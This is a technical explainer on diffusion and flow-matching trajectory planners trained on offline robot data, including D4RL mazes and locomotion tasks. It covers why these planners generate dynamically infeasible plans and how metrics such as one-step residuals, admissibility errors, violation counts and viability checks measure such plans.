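# Infeasible plans from generative trajectory models: why they fail on execution and how to measure it

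## How a generative planner turns recorded behaviour into a plan

A generative planner is a machine-learning model that learns from recordings of past behaviour to produce new plans. Each plan is a sequence of future states, usually with the actions meant to reach them. Most generative planners use diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Researchers test them mostly on simulated robots, and some now apply them to robot arms and driving.

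A robot has to cross a maze. It has no map and no formula for how its motors move it, and its owners do not want it to learn by hitting walls, but it has a log of earlier runs. Learning to act from a fixed log, with no further experiment, is called offline reinforcement learning, and the maze is one of its standard exercises. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) provides a collection of such logs, each paired with a simulator for testing. The log for its largest two-dimensional maze has four million time steps, generated by a hand-written program that picked random goals, worked out waypoints and steered a ball from one to the next. Such a log may contain a run from A to B and another from B to C but none from A to C, so to get from A to C a planner has to join pieces of different runs.

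### A plan as a matrix

In this maze the state consists of four numbers, two for position and two for velocity, and the action of two, the acceleration in each direction. A plan sets these side by side, one column per time step:

$$\tau = \begin{bmatrix} s_0 & s_1 & \dots & s_{H-1} \\ a_0 & a_1 & \dots & a_{H-1} \end{bmatrix}$$

The number of columns, H, is the horizon. With a horizon of 384 steps, a typical setting for the large maze, the plan contains 2,304 numbers. A neural network can process this much like a small image, which is why methods for generating images also worked for plans.

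In a recorded run, neighbouring columns obey the dynamics, s' = f(s, a), because a real or simulated system produced them. Neighbouring columns in a generated matrix come from the model instead, so they may not obey the dynamics.

### One step at a time, or all at once

An older way to plan from a log is to train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, then search over action sequences using this learned forward model. To look fifty steps ahead, the program feeds each prediction, along with its error, back in as the next input. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if each prediction is off by at most ε, and the model stretches small differences between states by a factor L at each step, the error after H steps can grow roughly as ε·L^H/(L − 1). With ε = 1 mm, L = 1.1 and H = 50, that is more than a metre.

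If L is below 1, errors fade instead of growing, so how they develop depends a good deal on the system. Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, varied the system, the data collection and the training, and found that the system's dynamics had the most influence on the size and shape of the error. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in experiments on the D4RL logs, methods using one-step models did best on most tasks when they simulated only one or two steps ahead. A diffusion model that predicted the whole sequence at once did better over long horizons.

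Sampling the whole plan at once means that no prediction becomes the input to the next. The drawback is that it also removes the step in which a forward model computes each state, however inaccurately, from the state and action before it.

### Sampling a plan from noise

Most diffusion planners descend from Diffuser, which Michael Janner and colleagues introduced in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022). They wanted to build as much of the planning as possible into the model, so that sampling from it would be nearly the same as planning.

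Training starts by spoiling good data. The program cuts a stretch of H steps from the log, τ⁰, draws a matrix ε of Gaussian noise of the same size, and mixes the two. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, write the mixture as

$$\tau^i = \sqrt{\alpha_i}\,\tau^0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_i}\,\epsilon$$

The superscript i counts levels of noise, not time steps. As i rises, α falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and at the top level almost nothing of the recorded run survives. The network sees the mixture and the noise level and has to guess the noise. Training adjusts its weights θ to reduce the average squared error of the guess:

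$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\|^2$$

To produce a plan, the program runs the process backwards:

1. It fills the matrix with random noise.
2. It overwrites the first state with the robot's actual state and, in the maze, the last state with the goal.
3. The network estimates the noise in the matrix. The program removes part of it and adds back a smaller amount of fresh noise.
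4. It overwrites the fixed states again and returns to step 3, until it reaches the lowest noise level.

The overwriting is a form of inpainting, which image models use to fill in a missing patch of a photograph. Here the model is given the two ends of a route and fills in everything between them. Diffuser used 20 rounds of denoising for its running robots and 100 for stacking blocks.

The network's guess also has a geometrical meaning, on which much of the later theory rests. Suppose that the log held a single run, τ⁰. The noised versions of it would form a Gaussian cloud centred on √α·τ⁰, and at any point in the cloud the gradient of the log probability density would be −ε/√(1−α). This gradient is the score: the direction in which a noised plan becomes more probable fastest. With many runs in the log, several could have produced the same noised matrix, and the best guess in the squared-error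 sense is an average over them. The relation still holds:

$$\nabla_{\tau^i} \log p(\tau^i) \approx -\,\frac{\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_i}}$$

A network that has learned to predict noise has also learned the score, which is the direction in which log probability density increases fastest. Each denoising step therefore moves the plan slightly towards plans like the recorded ones, with some randomness added.

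### Steering the sample towards a goal

Left alone, the process yields plans typical of the log, good and bad. There are two common ways to get better ones.

Guidance changes each denoising step to favour plans with high return. Diffuser uses classifier guidance, in which a second network, J, is trained to predict the return of the clean plan from a noised copy. At every step, the program computes the gradient of J, which is the direction of change to the plan that raises the predicted return fastest, and shifts the next sample in that direction. A multiplier ω, the guidance scale, sets the size of the shift. *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduces Decision Diffuser, which uses classifier-free guidance and needs no second network. Its single noise network is trained sometimes with the plan's return y as an extra input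 and sometimes with a blank, ∅. During sampling, y is set to a high return, and ω amplifies the difference between the network's two noise predictions: ε̂ = ε(∅) + ω·(ε(y) − ε(∅)).

In candidate selection, the planner samples many plans from the same starting state without changing the denoising process, scores each with a learned value estimate, and the robot acts on the highest-scoring plan. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained and evaluated over 6,000 diffusion models on D4RL tasks. They found that candidate selection did best overall, though it came slightly behind classifier-free guidance in a simulated kitchen domain. They hypothesize that selection works when the log already contains plenty of near-optimal behaviour, which is true of the maze logs but mostly not of the kitchen logs. Both methods favour plans with high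 estimated return, and this can lead them to favour impossible plans.

### Other generators

Flow matching also starts from noise, but the network learns a velocity field, which gives the direction and speed at which each point should move so that the noise distribution becomes the data distribution. The program then follows this field from start to finish to produce a plan. An autoregressive transformer, the architecture used in language models, generates the plan in order and conditions each entry on those before it, so the model's outputs again become its inputs. *Diffusion Forcing* (2024) falls between the two approaches. Each time step has its own noise level, so the near future can be settled while the far future is still noisy.

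Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, reserve the term "diffusion policy" for models that generate only actions. Unlike a planner, such a model predicts no states, so there is no planned path to compare with the actual one.

### From plan to movement

If the plan contains actions, the robot can execute them directly, but many planners generate only states. Ajay and colleagues chose this design because states change smoothly, while action sequences, often joint torques, are jagged and hard to model. They recover the actions afterwards with an inverse dynamics model, a = f_φ(s, s'), which is a network trained on the same log to predict the action that led from one state to the next. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues (2025), the two designs performed about equally in the simple maze, and states plus inverse dynamics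 did much better on the robots with more joints. However, an inverse dynamics model returns an action for any pair of states, even if no action leads from one to the other.

The other route is to use a tracking controller. In driving, *PC-Diffuser* (2026) uses a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard feedback controller, to turn a diffusion planner's waypoints into acceleration and steering. According to *Diffusion Forcing*, Diffuser's maze code ignores the planned actions and passes the planned states to a hand-written PD (proportional-derivative) controller, which pushes the ball according to its errors in position and velocity. When the planned actions are applied to the ball directly, it strays far from the planned states and the score drops sharply. Diffuser's published maze scores therefore reflect both the planner and the controller.

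Open-loop execution means carrying out the plan without correction. In closed-loop execution, the system corrects itself using what it observes, most often by replanning, which means taking the plan's first action, observing the resulting state and sampling a new plan from there. Diffuser replans when controlling running robots. In Maze2D it plans once and follows that plan, so the planning is open-loop even though the low-level PD controller corrects small deviations.

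### The test tasks and how to read their scores

Nearly all the evidence on infeasible plans comes from a few simulated tasks. Four are D4RL domains, and Janner and colleagues added Multi2D and the block-stacking task, for which they trained on 10,000 demonstrations.

| Task | What the system must do | Source of the recordings | Meaning of a score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | Move a ball through a maze to a fixed goal | Waypoint planner with a PD controller, heading for random goals | The return of that hand-written controller |
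| Multi2D | The same, with a new goal in each episode | As Maze2D | As Maze2D |
| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot with eight joints to a goal; reward only on arrival | A trained goal-reaching policy following waypoints | Arrival in every episode |
| MuJoCo locomotion | Make a simulated hopper, walker or "half-cheetah" run | Policies at various stages of training | A reinforcement-learning agent serving as expert |
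| Kitchen | Use a nine-jointed arm on a microwave, kettle, cabinets and lights | Human demonstrations | An estimate of the maximum possible |
| Block stacking | Stack blocks freely, stack them in a given order, or rearrange them | Generated demonstrations | A perfectly executed stack |

The tasks are difficult for a planner in different ways. Maze2D has trivial mechanics but long routes, and it is easy to see when a planned path crosses a wall. Locomotion tasks have short horizons (32 steps in Diffuser) but involve contact forces that can't be checked by eye. AntMaze combines long routes with legged locomotion.

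For the D4RL tasks, papers report normalised return:

$$\text{normalised return} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random policy's return}}{\text{expert's return} - \text{random policy's return}}$$

As the table shows, the "expert" changes from task to task, so a score of 90 in one domain is hard to compare with 90 in another. Scores can also exceed 100. In the large Maze2D maze, Diffuser scores 123 and Diffusion Veteran, the planner that came out of the 6,000-model comparison, scores 203.6. Reward there depends on the current distance to the goal, so an agent that reaches the goal sooner than the hand-written controller and stays there collects more. Comparisons also depend on the dataset version. *Minari* (2026) regenerated the D4RL logs on maintained software and warns that scores on its Point Maze tasks, which use different reference returns, are not comparable with published Maze2D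 results.

Normalised return measures the outcome after control and any replanning. A planner can score well while some of its plans are impossible if something downstream compensates for them or the value estimate ranks them too low to be selected.

### What the training loss rewards

The loss compares the true noise with the network's estimate of it, which is computed from the noised plan and the noise level. It does not include the dynamics f, walls or motor limits, so it penalises a ten-centimetre error in a planned position equally whether the error is along a corridor or into the wall.

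Training favours plans that resemble the recordings, and the loss has no term for whether the robot could execute them, so feasibility enters only through the data. Every recorded run obeyed the dynamics, so a model that reproduced the distribution of recorded runs exactly would sample only feasible plans. A trained network only approximates that distribution and, because of how networks generalise from a finite log, cannot guarantee that any particular transition is feasible. *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2023) attributes the lack of a guarantee to the nature of diffusion models as generative models. Switching to plain flow matching does not provide a guarantee either. *SAD-Flower* (2025) describes both flow matching and Diffuser as producing trajectories without ensuring safety or consistency with the dynamics.

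## Defining a feasible plan and checking one against known dynamics

A plan is feasible if the real system can produce every transition in it and it breaks no stated constraint. Before anyone can check this for a particular robot, someone has to write down its dynamics, its limits and its constraints. Chen and Paternain (2025), in *PAD-TRO*, do so for a quadrotor flying between pillars. For a plan with N transitions, from s₀ to s_N, their conditions are:

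$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t),\quad a_{\min}\le a_t\le a_{\max},\quad s_{\min}\le s_t\le s_{\max},\quad g(s_t)\le 0,\quad s_N\in\mathcal{S}_{\text{end}}$$

The first condition requires the plan to follow the system's dynamics. The next two keep the motor commands and the state (such as a speed or joint angle) within bounds. The condition on g keeps the plan out of obstacles, where g is positive. The last condition requires the plan to end in a chosen region.

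*SAD-Flower* groups similar conditions into safe states, admissible actions and consistency with the dynamics. A plan can fail any one of these alone, by passing through an obstacle, requiring more torque than a motor has, or containing a jump between states that no action can produce. *SAD-Flower* uses "admissible" for an action within its limits, but *DDAT* (Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a whole sequence of states that some sequence of permitted actions produces exactly.

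The second definition leads to a useful object, the reachable set of a state, which contains every next state that a permitted action can produce. Take a cart on a rail, with position x in metres, velocity v in metres per second and steps of 0.1 s:

$$x' = x + 0.1\,v,\qquad v' = v + 0.1\,a,\qquad |a|\le 2$$

From x = 0.10 and v = 1.0, the next position must be 0.20 whatever the motor does, and the next velocity can be anything from 0.8 to 1.2. In the position-velocity plane, the reachable set is therefore a line segment, which has no area. Real robots also have thin reachable sets, because they have fewer motors than state variables. For example, the quadruped that Bouvier and colleagues simulate has 37 state variables and 12 actions. A model that samples states from a continuous distribution will almost never produce one that is exactly in such a set, so practical checks measure how far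 a plan is from feasible and compare that distance with a tolerance.

### Viability

A car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m to stop, but an obstacle lies 30 m ahead and there is no room to swerve.

In a two-second plan, a car brakes as hard as possible, covers 28 m and ends at 8 m/s, 2 m short of an obstacle. Every transition obeys the dynamics, the brakes stay within their limits and no planned state touches the obstacle. However, a collision was already unavoidable when the plan began, and the car hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s about 0.3 s after the plan ends.

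*Safe Value Functions* (2021) describes such states as ones in which the system has not yet failed but can no longer avoid failing. The states from which it can avoid failure for ever make up the viability kernel. *VBOC* (2023), a paper on robot arms, defines it for a system with permitted states S and permitted actions A as

$$\mathcal{V}=\{\,s_0\in\mathcal{S}\;:\;\text{there are actions } a_0,a_1,\dots\in\mathcal{A}\text{ that keep every later } s_t \text{ in }\mathcal{S}\,\}$$

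For the car, the kernel contains every state whose distance to the obstacle is at least v²/12. At 30 m, the maximum speed is about 19 m/s, so driving about 1 m/s slower would have kept the car in the kernel.

Feasibility covers only the steps inside the horizon, so viability needs a separate check. One option is a longer horizon. The car takes 3.3 s to stop, so a four-second plan would have had to include the collision. Another is to put a condition on the last state, such as being able to stop before the obstacle. This plan fails that condition because it ends 2 m from the obstacle at 8 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes 5.3 m. A cruder condition is that every plan must end at a standstill, which works for a car but not for a hopping robot in mid-air.

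Few systems have a kernel as simple as the car's. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) uses a grid of states instead. The standard algorithm removes each grid state from which no permitted action leads to a remaining state, and repeats this until there are no more to remove. The result approaches the true kernel as the grid becomes finer, but the grid grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 50 values per variable, a system with two variables needs 2,500 cells, and a simulated hopper with 12 needs more than 10²⁰. Larger systems therefore need approximations. For example, Ioannidis (2025), in *Viability estimation for diffusion-based planning*, trains filters to predict whether a sampled plan will succeed later on.

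### What feasibility leaves out

An infeasible plan contains something that the system cannot do or that a stated rule forbids, such as moving a ball through a wall. A feasible plan can still be bad or look strange, and several other faults are easy to confuse with infeasibility.

A feasible plan can still be **unsafe**. The car's two-second plan is one example. Another is a plan that swings a robot arm through a space where someone may be standing. That plan is feasible if nobody wrote a constraint about people.

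A feasible plan can still have a low return. In Maze2D, leaving the ball where it is, far from the goal, is feasible but earns almost nothing. A high estimated return also doesn't make a plan feasible. Lu and colleagues treat feasibility and estimated return as separate signals in their work on action gating, because the value estimate measures how desirable a plan is in the long run, not whether the robot can carry out its first step.

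A shortcut can be feasible even if few recorded runs take it. In Maze2D, Lee and Choi found that Diffuser sometimes missed viable shortcuts. When they pushed its samples towards less probable regions, it covered more of the possible routes but also tended to produce infeasible ones. Low probability under the model is therefore weak evidence that a plan is infeasible.

Resemblance to the recorded data doesn't determine whether a plan is feasible. If the robot drives forwards along a corridor in every recorded run, it may still be able to follow a plan that reverses along it. The data can also be infeasible itself. *DynaFlow* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used a 2.54-second gallop made by fitting motion capture of a German shepherd to the skeleton of a robot dog. The fitting ignored forces and motor limits and left artifacts such as feet below the ground, so a planner that reproduced this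 gallop perfectly would produce an infeasible plan.

### Checking a plan that contains actions

If the plan includes actions and f is available, usually as a simulator, the check is simple. The program sets the simulator to each planned state, applies the planned action for one step and compares the result with the next planned state. The difference is the one-step residual:

$$r_t = s_{t+1}-f(s_t,a_t)$$

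Several published metrics are this residual in different forms. Lee and Choi (2025), in *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners*, use Dynamic MSE, the squared length of the residual for one transition, with f* standing for the true dynamics. Chen and Paternain average the same quantity over the plan and call it the dynamic feasibility error. *SAD-Flower* takes half the sum:

$$\text{Dynamic MSE}=\|f^*(s,a)-s'\|^2,\qquad \text{err}_f=\frac1N\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\|r_t\|^2,\qquad V=\frac12\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\|r_t\|^2$$

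An average can hide a single large error. One jump of 15 cm in a plan of 100 transitions gives a mean squared error of 0.000225 m². An error of 1.5 cm at every step gives the same mean, but only the jump might take the robot through a wall. Reporting the largest residual as well, or the whole distribution, helps reveal such jumps. In their stitching work, Lee and Choi measured the errors where two pieces of trajectory meet, because they expected trouble there, and plotted them on a logarithmic scale.

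In their earlier work on manifold projection, Lee and Choi measured the Dynamic MSE of ordinary Diffuser plans on the locomotion tasks. When Diffuser was trained on logs that mix mediocre and expert runs, the error was 0.027 for the hopper, 0.363 for the half-cheetah and 0.391 for the walker. When it was trained on logs from an agent that was still learning, the errors were about twice as large, at 0.049, 0.710 and 0.829 respectively.

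A plan with zero dynamics residual can still collide or miss the goal. Chen and Paternain ran several planners on 100 random quadrotor tasks. Model-Based Diffusion generates only actions and obtains the states by simulating them, so its dynamic feasibility error is zero by construction. It collided in 32% of the trials and ended 0.60 m from the goal on average. DRAX penalises violations of the dynamics without ruling them out. It finished much closer to the goal, at 0.15 m, but its feasibility error was 3.3 and only 21% of its trials were free of collisions. The paper counts any trial without a collision as a success, even if the plan violates the dynamics, so its success rate should be read together with the feasibility error.

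A large residual can also mean that the planned action is wrong but some other permitted action would connect the two planned states. The wrong action matters little if a tracking controller follows the states and ignores the planned actions, as in Diffuser's maze code, but it matters a great deal if the robot executes the planned actions open-loop.

### Checking a plan that contains only states

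For a plan without actions, the check has to find the best action for each transition. Bouvier and colleagues define an inverse dynamics model for this purpose:

$$ID(s,s')=\arg\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\|s'-f(s,a)\|$$

Unlike the inverse dynamics networks that planners use to produce actions, this one is a search through a simulator, and they use it only for evaluation. It supports two metrics. Writing s̃ for planned states, the statewise admissibility error (SAE) is the distance from a planned next state to the nearest state that a permitted action can reach:

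$$\text{SAE}_t=\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\|\tilde s_{t+1}-f(s_t,a)\|$$

The cumulative admissibility error (CAE) compares the entire plan with a trajectory that the system can follow. Starting from the plan's first state, the program picks the action that leads closest to the second planned state, moves to the state that this action actually produces, aims from there at the third planned state, and so on:

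$$\text{CAE}(\tilde\tau)=\|\{\tilde s_1,\dots,\tilde s_N\}-\{s_1,\dots,s_N\}\|,\qquad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,ID(s_t,\tilde s_{t+1}))$$

To see how the two differ, suppose a planner proposes the (position, velocity) states (0, 1.0), (0.10, 1.0), (0.35, 1.1) and (0.46, 1.1) for the cart.

| Planned state | Acceleration needed | Reached from the previous planned state | One-step error | Reached by following the plan from the start | Gap to the plan |
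|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.0) | – | – | – | (0, 1.0) | 0 |
| (0.10, 1.0) | 0 | (0.10, 1.0) | 0 | (0.10, 1.0) | 0 |
| (0.35, 1.1) | 1 | (0.20, 1.1) | 0.15 | (0.20, 1.1) | 0.15 |
| (0.46, 1.1) | 0 | (0.46, 1.1) | 0 | (0.31, 1.1) | 0.15 |

This plan would pass a check of the velocities alone, since the accelerations of 0, 1 and 0 are all within the limit of 2. But one position is 0.15 m too far along, because the plan moves the cart 0.25 m in a step, and at 1.0 m/s it covers only 0.10 m.

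The one-step error returns to zero for the last transition, because that transition is valid for a cart at 0.35 m. The real cart is at 0.20 m, though, and remains 0.15 m behind the plan. The cumulative error is √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.21, and the dynamic feasibility error is 0.15²/3 = 0.0075. The one-step error is better for locating the fault, and the cumulative error is better for estimating how far the execution will end up from the plan.

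The definition of the SAE does not specify whether s_t is the planned state or the corrected one. In this example, the average error is 0.05 if each step starts from the planned state and 0.10 if it starts from the corrected state. Anyone reporting the metric should say which they used.

The cumulative error can also overstate a plan's distance from the nearest feasible trajectory, because the procedure picks the best action one step at a time, even if a slightly worse choice now would allow a much closer match later. This barely matters for the cart, where a slightly faster start gives a feasible trajectory 0.210 from the plan instead of 0.212. It can matter a lot for legged robots. Bouvier and colleagues sampled a hopper plan that closely matched a recorded run. When they corrected it step by step in a similar way, the result drifted far from the plan, although the recorded run was feasible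 and much closer. A small cumulative error therefore shows that a feasible trajectory lies near the plan, but there may be one nearby even when the error is large.

### How far ordinary diffusion plans miss

Bouvier and colleagues applied both metrics to 100 plans from each of several diffusion models. The table shows the results for models without any repair step, along with the check's error on trajectories known to be feasible, which should be zero.

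| System | Plan contains | SAE | CAE | SAE on feasible runs | CAE on feasible runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | States | 0.11 | 1.7 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Walker | States and actions | 0.31 | 3.9 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.062 |
| Half-cheetah | States and actions | 0.28 | 4.6 | 5.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.031 |
| Quadcopter | States | 0.26 | 0.96 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Quadcopter | States and actions | 0.32 | 1.5 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

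The last two columns show the smallest error the check can detect. If the search for the best action is off by some amount, even a perfect plan will appear to be off by that amount. The plans' errors are far above this limit on all four systems, and the closest, the walker's cumulative error, is about 60 times the limit, so these models do generate transitions that the simulated robots cannot make.

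It is harder to tell how serious the errors are, because the metric combines positions, angles and velocities in one number. An error of 0.11 for the hopper, for example, does not mean 11 cm. Robots with larger errors also do not necessarily fail more often. When the researchers took the plans that contained actions and executed them open-loop, the half-cheetah had a survival rate of 87%, compared with 65% for the quadcopter and 58% for the walker, even though its cumulative error was the largest.

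Finding the best action precisely enough is difficult. One of the researchers' methods tries every combination of extreme motor commands, blends the resulting states to get as close as possible to the planned one, then repeats the search in a smaller region around the blended action. The other makes random changes to the action and keeps those that help. The number of extreme combinations grows from 8 with three motors to 4,096 with twelve. For the quadcopter, the researchers had to use their knowledge of the propellers' inertia. Neither method was precise enough in a reasonable time for the quadrupeds, the robots they tested on hardware, and they have no admissibility figures for state plans on those robots.

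If the equations of motion are available, there is another way to handle legged robots. Stölzle, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PhysibleMDM*, compute the accelerations that a planned motion implies, then solve for the joint torques and ground forces that come closest to producing them. The torques have to stay within the motors' limits. The ground can push on a foot but not pull it, and the sideways force has to be small enough for friction to hold. The difference between the acceleration these forces produce and the planned one is the residual:

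$$e_t=\dot\nu_t^{\,ID}-\dot\nu_t$$

The solver always returns permitted torques and forces, even for an impossible motion, so only a residual near zero shows that the planned acceleration is possible. Stölzle and colleagues check separately for feet that sink into the ground or slide along it. They also have to assume which feet touch the ground at each moment, and a wrong assumption can change whether a plan passes.

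### Counting broken constraints

Walls, speed limits and forbidden regions need a different kind of check, which usually counts violations. The simplest measure is the constraint violation rate, the number of violations divided by the number of cases checked. This rate depends on what counts as a case. If one state in a 384-state plan is inside a wall, the violation rate is 0.26% when each state is a case and 100% when the whole plan is a single case.

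A count also doesn't show how large a violation is. *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (2026) therefore reports the worst safety margin along a trajectory, min φ(s_t), where φ is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A plan that is safe for 383 steps but 20 cm inside a forbidden region at one step gets a margin of −20 cm. The paper also separates failures into hitting a wall, entering an unsafe region and running out of time. Running out of time may have nothing to do with feasibility.

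Counting each type of violation separately can show differences that don't appear in the overall share of feasible plans. *Trajectory Generation with Endpoint Regulation and Momentum-Aware Dynamics for Visually Impaired Scenarios* (2026) compares a new method for assistive navigation with a baseline. The overall share of feasible candidates was similar, but the new method produced far fewer candidates with excessive curvature or abrupt turns.

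Checking only the planned states can miss a collision between them. In the cart's faulty step from 0.10 to 0.35, a wall between 0.20 and 0.30 would touch neither state. The check should cover the whole line between successive states, or test points along it that are closer together than the thickness of the thinnest wall.

Violation rates also depend on whether they are measured on the planned trajectory or on the one the vehicle follows under its controller. *SANDO* (2026) compares planners for environments with moving obstacles and reports that EGO-Swarm2 exceeded the speed limit at rates of 5.1–11.8% and FAPP at rates of 3.1–8.1%. These rates are for the planned trajectories and assume that the vehicle follows them perfectly. The published code for a third planner, I-MPC, also simulates tracking, so its violation rates include tracking errors and are not comparable with the other two.

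The artifact ratio, which Lee and Choi use in their work on manifold projection, is a count of a particular kind. They choose random pairs of start and goal positions in a maze, sample n plans for each pair and count the pair as failed if at least one plan crosses a wall. For M pairs:

$$\text{artifact ratio}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{at least one of the } n \text{ plans for pair } j \text{ crosses a wall}\big]$$

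The ratio therefore rises with the number of samples, even for the same planner. For Diffuser in the large maze, it was 0.50 with 10 plans per pair, 0.62 with 20 and 0.66 with 30. A caption in the paper describes the ratio as the fraction of trajectories that pass through walls, but that fraction should stay about the same as the sample grows.

If the artifact ratio is 0.50 with ten plans per start-goal pair, the share of bad plans could be anywhere from 5%, if each failed pair had one bad plan, to 50%, if all ten were bad. If every plan had the same independent chance of crossing a wall, that chance would be 6.7%, and the ratio would rise to 0.75 with 20 plans and 0.88 with 30. The measured ratios for 20 and 30 plans are well below these values, which suggests that the bad plans are concentrated in certain start-goal pairs.

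*Globalized Constrained Stein Variational Inference for Diverse Feasible Robot Motion Planning* (2026) instead reports the fraction of all returned samples that satisfy the constraints. That is the better figure for a robot that executes one random sample. If the robot samples many plans and executes the one with the highest estimated value, the relevant figure is the fraction of selected plans that are feasible, which may differ.

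### Setting a tolerance

Almost no generated state plan is exactly feasible, so a feasibility check needs an error tolerance. This tolerance should be no smaller than the error the check measures on recorded trajectories, because a smaller one would reject real runs.

Even a feasible trajectory can show errors when replayed. The MuJoCo simulator behind the locomotion tasks is deterministic, but small numerical differences between versions add up over a long run. Bouvier and colleagues could not replay the D4RL trajectories exactly, so they recorded their own. The half-cheetah was especially sensitive. Errors of about 10⁻¹² per step grew to a cumulative error of 0.03 on feasible runs, so they limited its horizon to 200 steps, compared with 300 for the hopper and walker. In such a system, cumulative error over the full horizon partly measures how unstable the robot is. Checking shorter stretches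 avoids some of this effect.

The upper limit depends on how much error the robot can tolerate during execution. Suppose a corridor leaves 20 cm on each side of the robot and its controller strays by up to 5 cm. The plan can then be off by 15 cm in total. If it has 383 transitions and the errors all point the same way, that allows only 0.4 mm per step. A tolerance of 1 mm per step would accept a plan that ends 38 cm from where the robot can be. It makes sense to set one limit for single steps, to catch jumps, and another for the accumulated error, to catch drift.

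Replanning relaxes the second limit. If the robot makes a new plan every ten steps, the same 15 cm allows an error of 15 mm per step, because the robot never executes the later steps of each plan. The early steps then matter most, and Lu and colleagues single out the first, since a robot that replans constantly may execute only that one.

Each part of the state needs its own tolerance, because a metre and a radian per second have no common scale. One way to combine them is to divide each component k of the residual by its tolerance ε_k and accept the plan only if no ratio exceeds 1:

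$$\max_{t,k}\frac{|r_{t,k}|}{\varepsilon_k}\le 1$$

The tolerances can come from trials in a simulator. The tester runs the actual controller on plans with errors of various sizes and records the largest error at which the robot stays within its safe margin.

### When f is only approximate

Outside a simulator, nobody knows f exactly. Bouvier and colleagues list their assumption of a perfect simulator as a limitation and suggest learning the dynamics from data instead. *SAD-Flower* suggests the same for tasks with complicated contact, and notes that errors in the learned model directly cause violations of the real dynamics.

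If the approximate model is never wrong by more than δ in one step, the true residual lies within δ of the measured one. With a tolerance of ε, this leaves three possible verdicts:

- Above ε + δ, the transition fails.
- At or below ε − δ, it passes.
- In between, the check cannot decide.

With a tolerance of 2 cm and a model error of 1 cm, the check can pass transitions with a measured residual of up to 1 cm and reject those above 3 cm. If the model error is larger than the tolerance, the check can still reject plans but never approve them.

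Researchers usually estimate δ by testing the model on recorded transitions held out from training. That estimate holds only for transitions like the recorded ones. An infeasible plan may contain very different ones, where the model's error could be much larger. Learned inverse models have a similar problem. Bouvier and colleagues found them too imprecise for long plans because their errors compound until the trajectory diverges.

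Some parts of f are reliable even when the rest is not. Position changes according to velocity whatever the motors do, so the cart's 15 cm jump is an error even if its mass and motor strength are unknown. The check must use the same integration rule as the data. One of MuJoCo's rules updates position with the new velocity instead of the old one. For the cart, checking with the wrong rule would make a feasible plan appear wrong by up to 2 cm per step.

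If friction or load is uncertain, the tester can repeat the check across the plausible range and see whether the verdict changes. For viability, using the worst plausible value is safer. If the car might brake at only 5 m/s² on a wet road, the tester should assume it needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, and the plan's last state should satisfy d ≥ v²/10 instead of d ≥ v²/12.

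## Why a model trained on feasible trajectories samples infeasible ones

Bouvier and colleagues measured infeasible plans from models trained only on feasible trajectories. Several causes produce such plans even before a planner uses any reward, and their effects on a plan differ.

### Blends of two valid routes

Recorded runs often fall into separate groups, such as those that pass a rock on the left and those that pass it on the right. Each group forms a mode, a peak in the probability density. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed that a diffusion model can generate samples between modes, where there is no data.

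Their simplest experiment used single numbers as data. They trained a model on 50,000 points from three narrow Gaussians centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, and then drew 100 million samples from it. Some samples fell in the gaps between the peaks, where the true density is practically zero and there were no training points.

The score explains why. For two equally common Gaussians, each a distance m from their midpoint and with standard deviation σ, the score at a distance x from the midpoint is

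$$\nabla \log p(x)=\frac{-x+m\tanh(mx/\sigma^2)}{\sigma^2}$$

Between the peaks at 1 and 2, m is 0.5, and the score goes from −189 at 1.49 to +189 at 1.51. The true score therefore pushes a sample hard towards the nearer peak and changes direction abruptly at the midpoint. Aithal and colleagues found that the network learned a smooth version of this jump. Training does little to sharpen it, because the midpoint is ten standard deviations from either peak. At low noise levels, almost no training examples lie there, so errors in that region add almost nothing to the loss.

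The smoothed score only weakly pushes a sample out of the gap between peaks, so the sample may still be there when denoising ends. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network with the true score, no samples ended up between the peaks.

More training data and more denoising steps each lowered the rate of in-between samples. When the third peak was moved from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between it and the peak at 2 than between the peaks at 1 and 2. A model trained on 25 Gaussians in a square grid produced blends only between nearest neighbours. When the grid was rotated into a diamond, so that peaks on the same horizontal line were no longer nearest neighbours, the horizontal blends disappeared.

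In a plan, the two peaks could be a route that passes 1 m to the left of a rock and one that passes 1 m to the right. Their average goes straight through the rock. For a system with linear dynamics, such as the cart, the average of two feasible trajectories also obeys the dynamics and the motor limits. The plan would look smooth and have a one-step residual of zero, and only a collision check would catch the error. For a legged robot, the average of a step with the left foot and a step with the right foot is not a valid step, so the plan would fail the dynamics check too.

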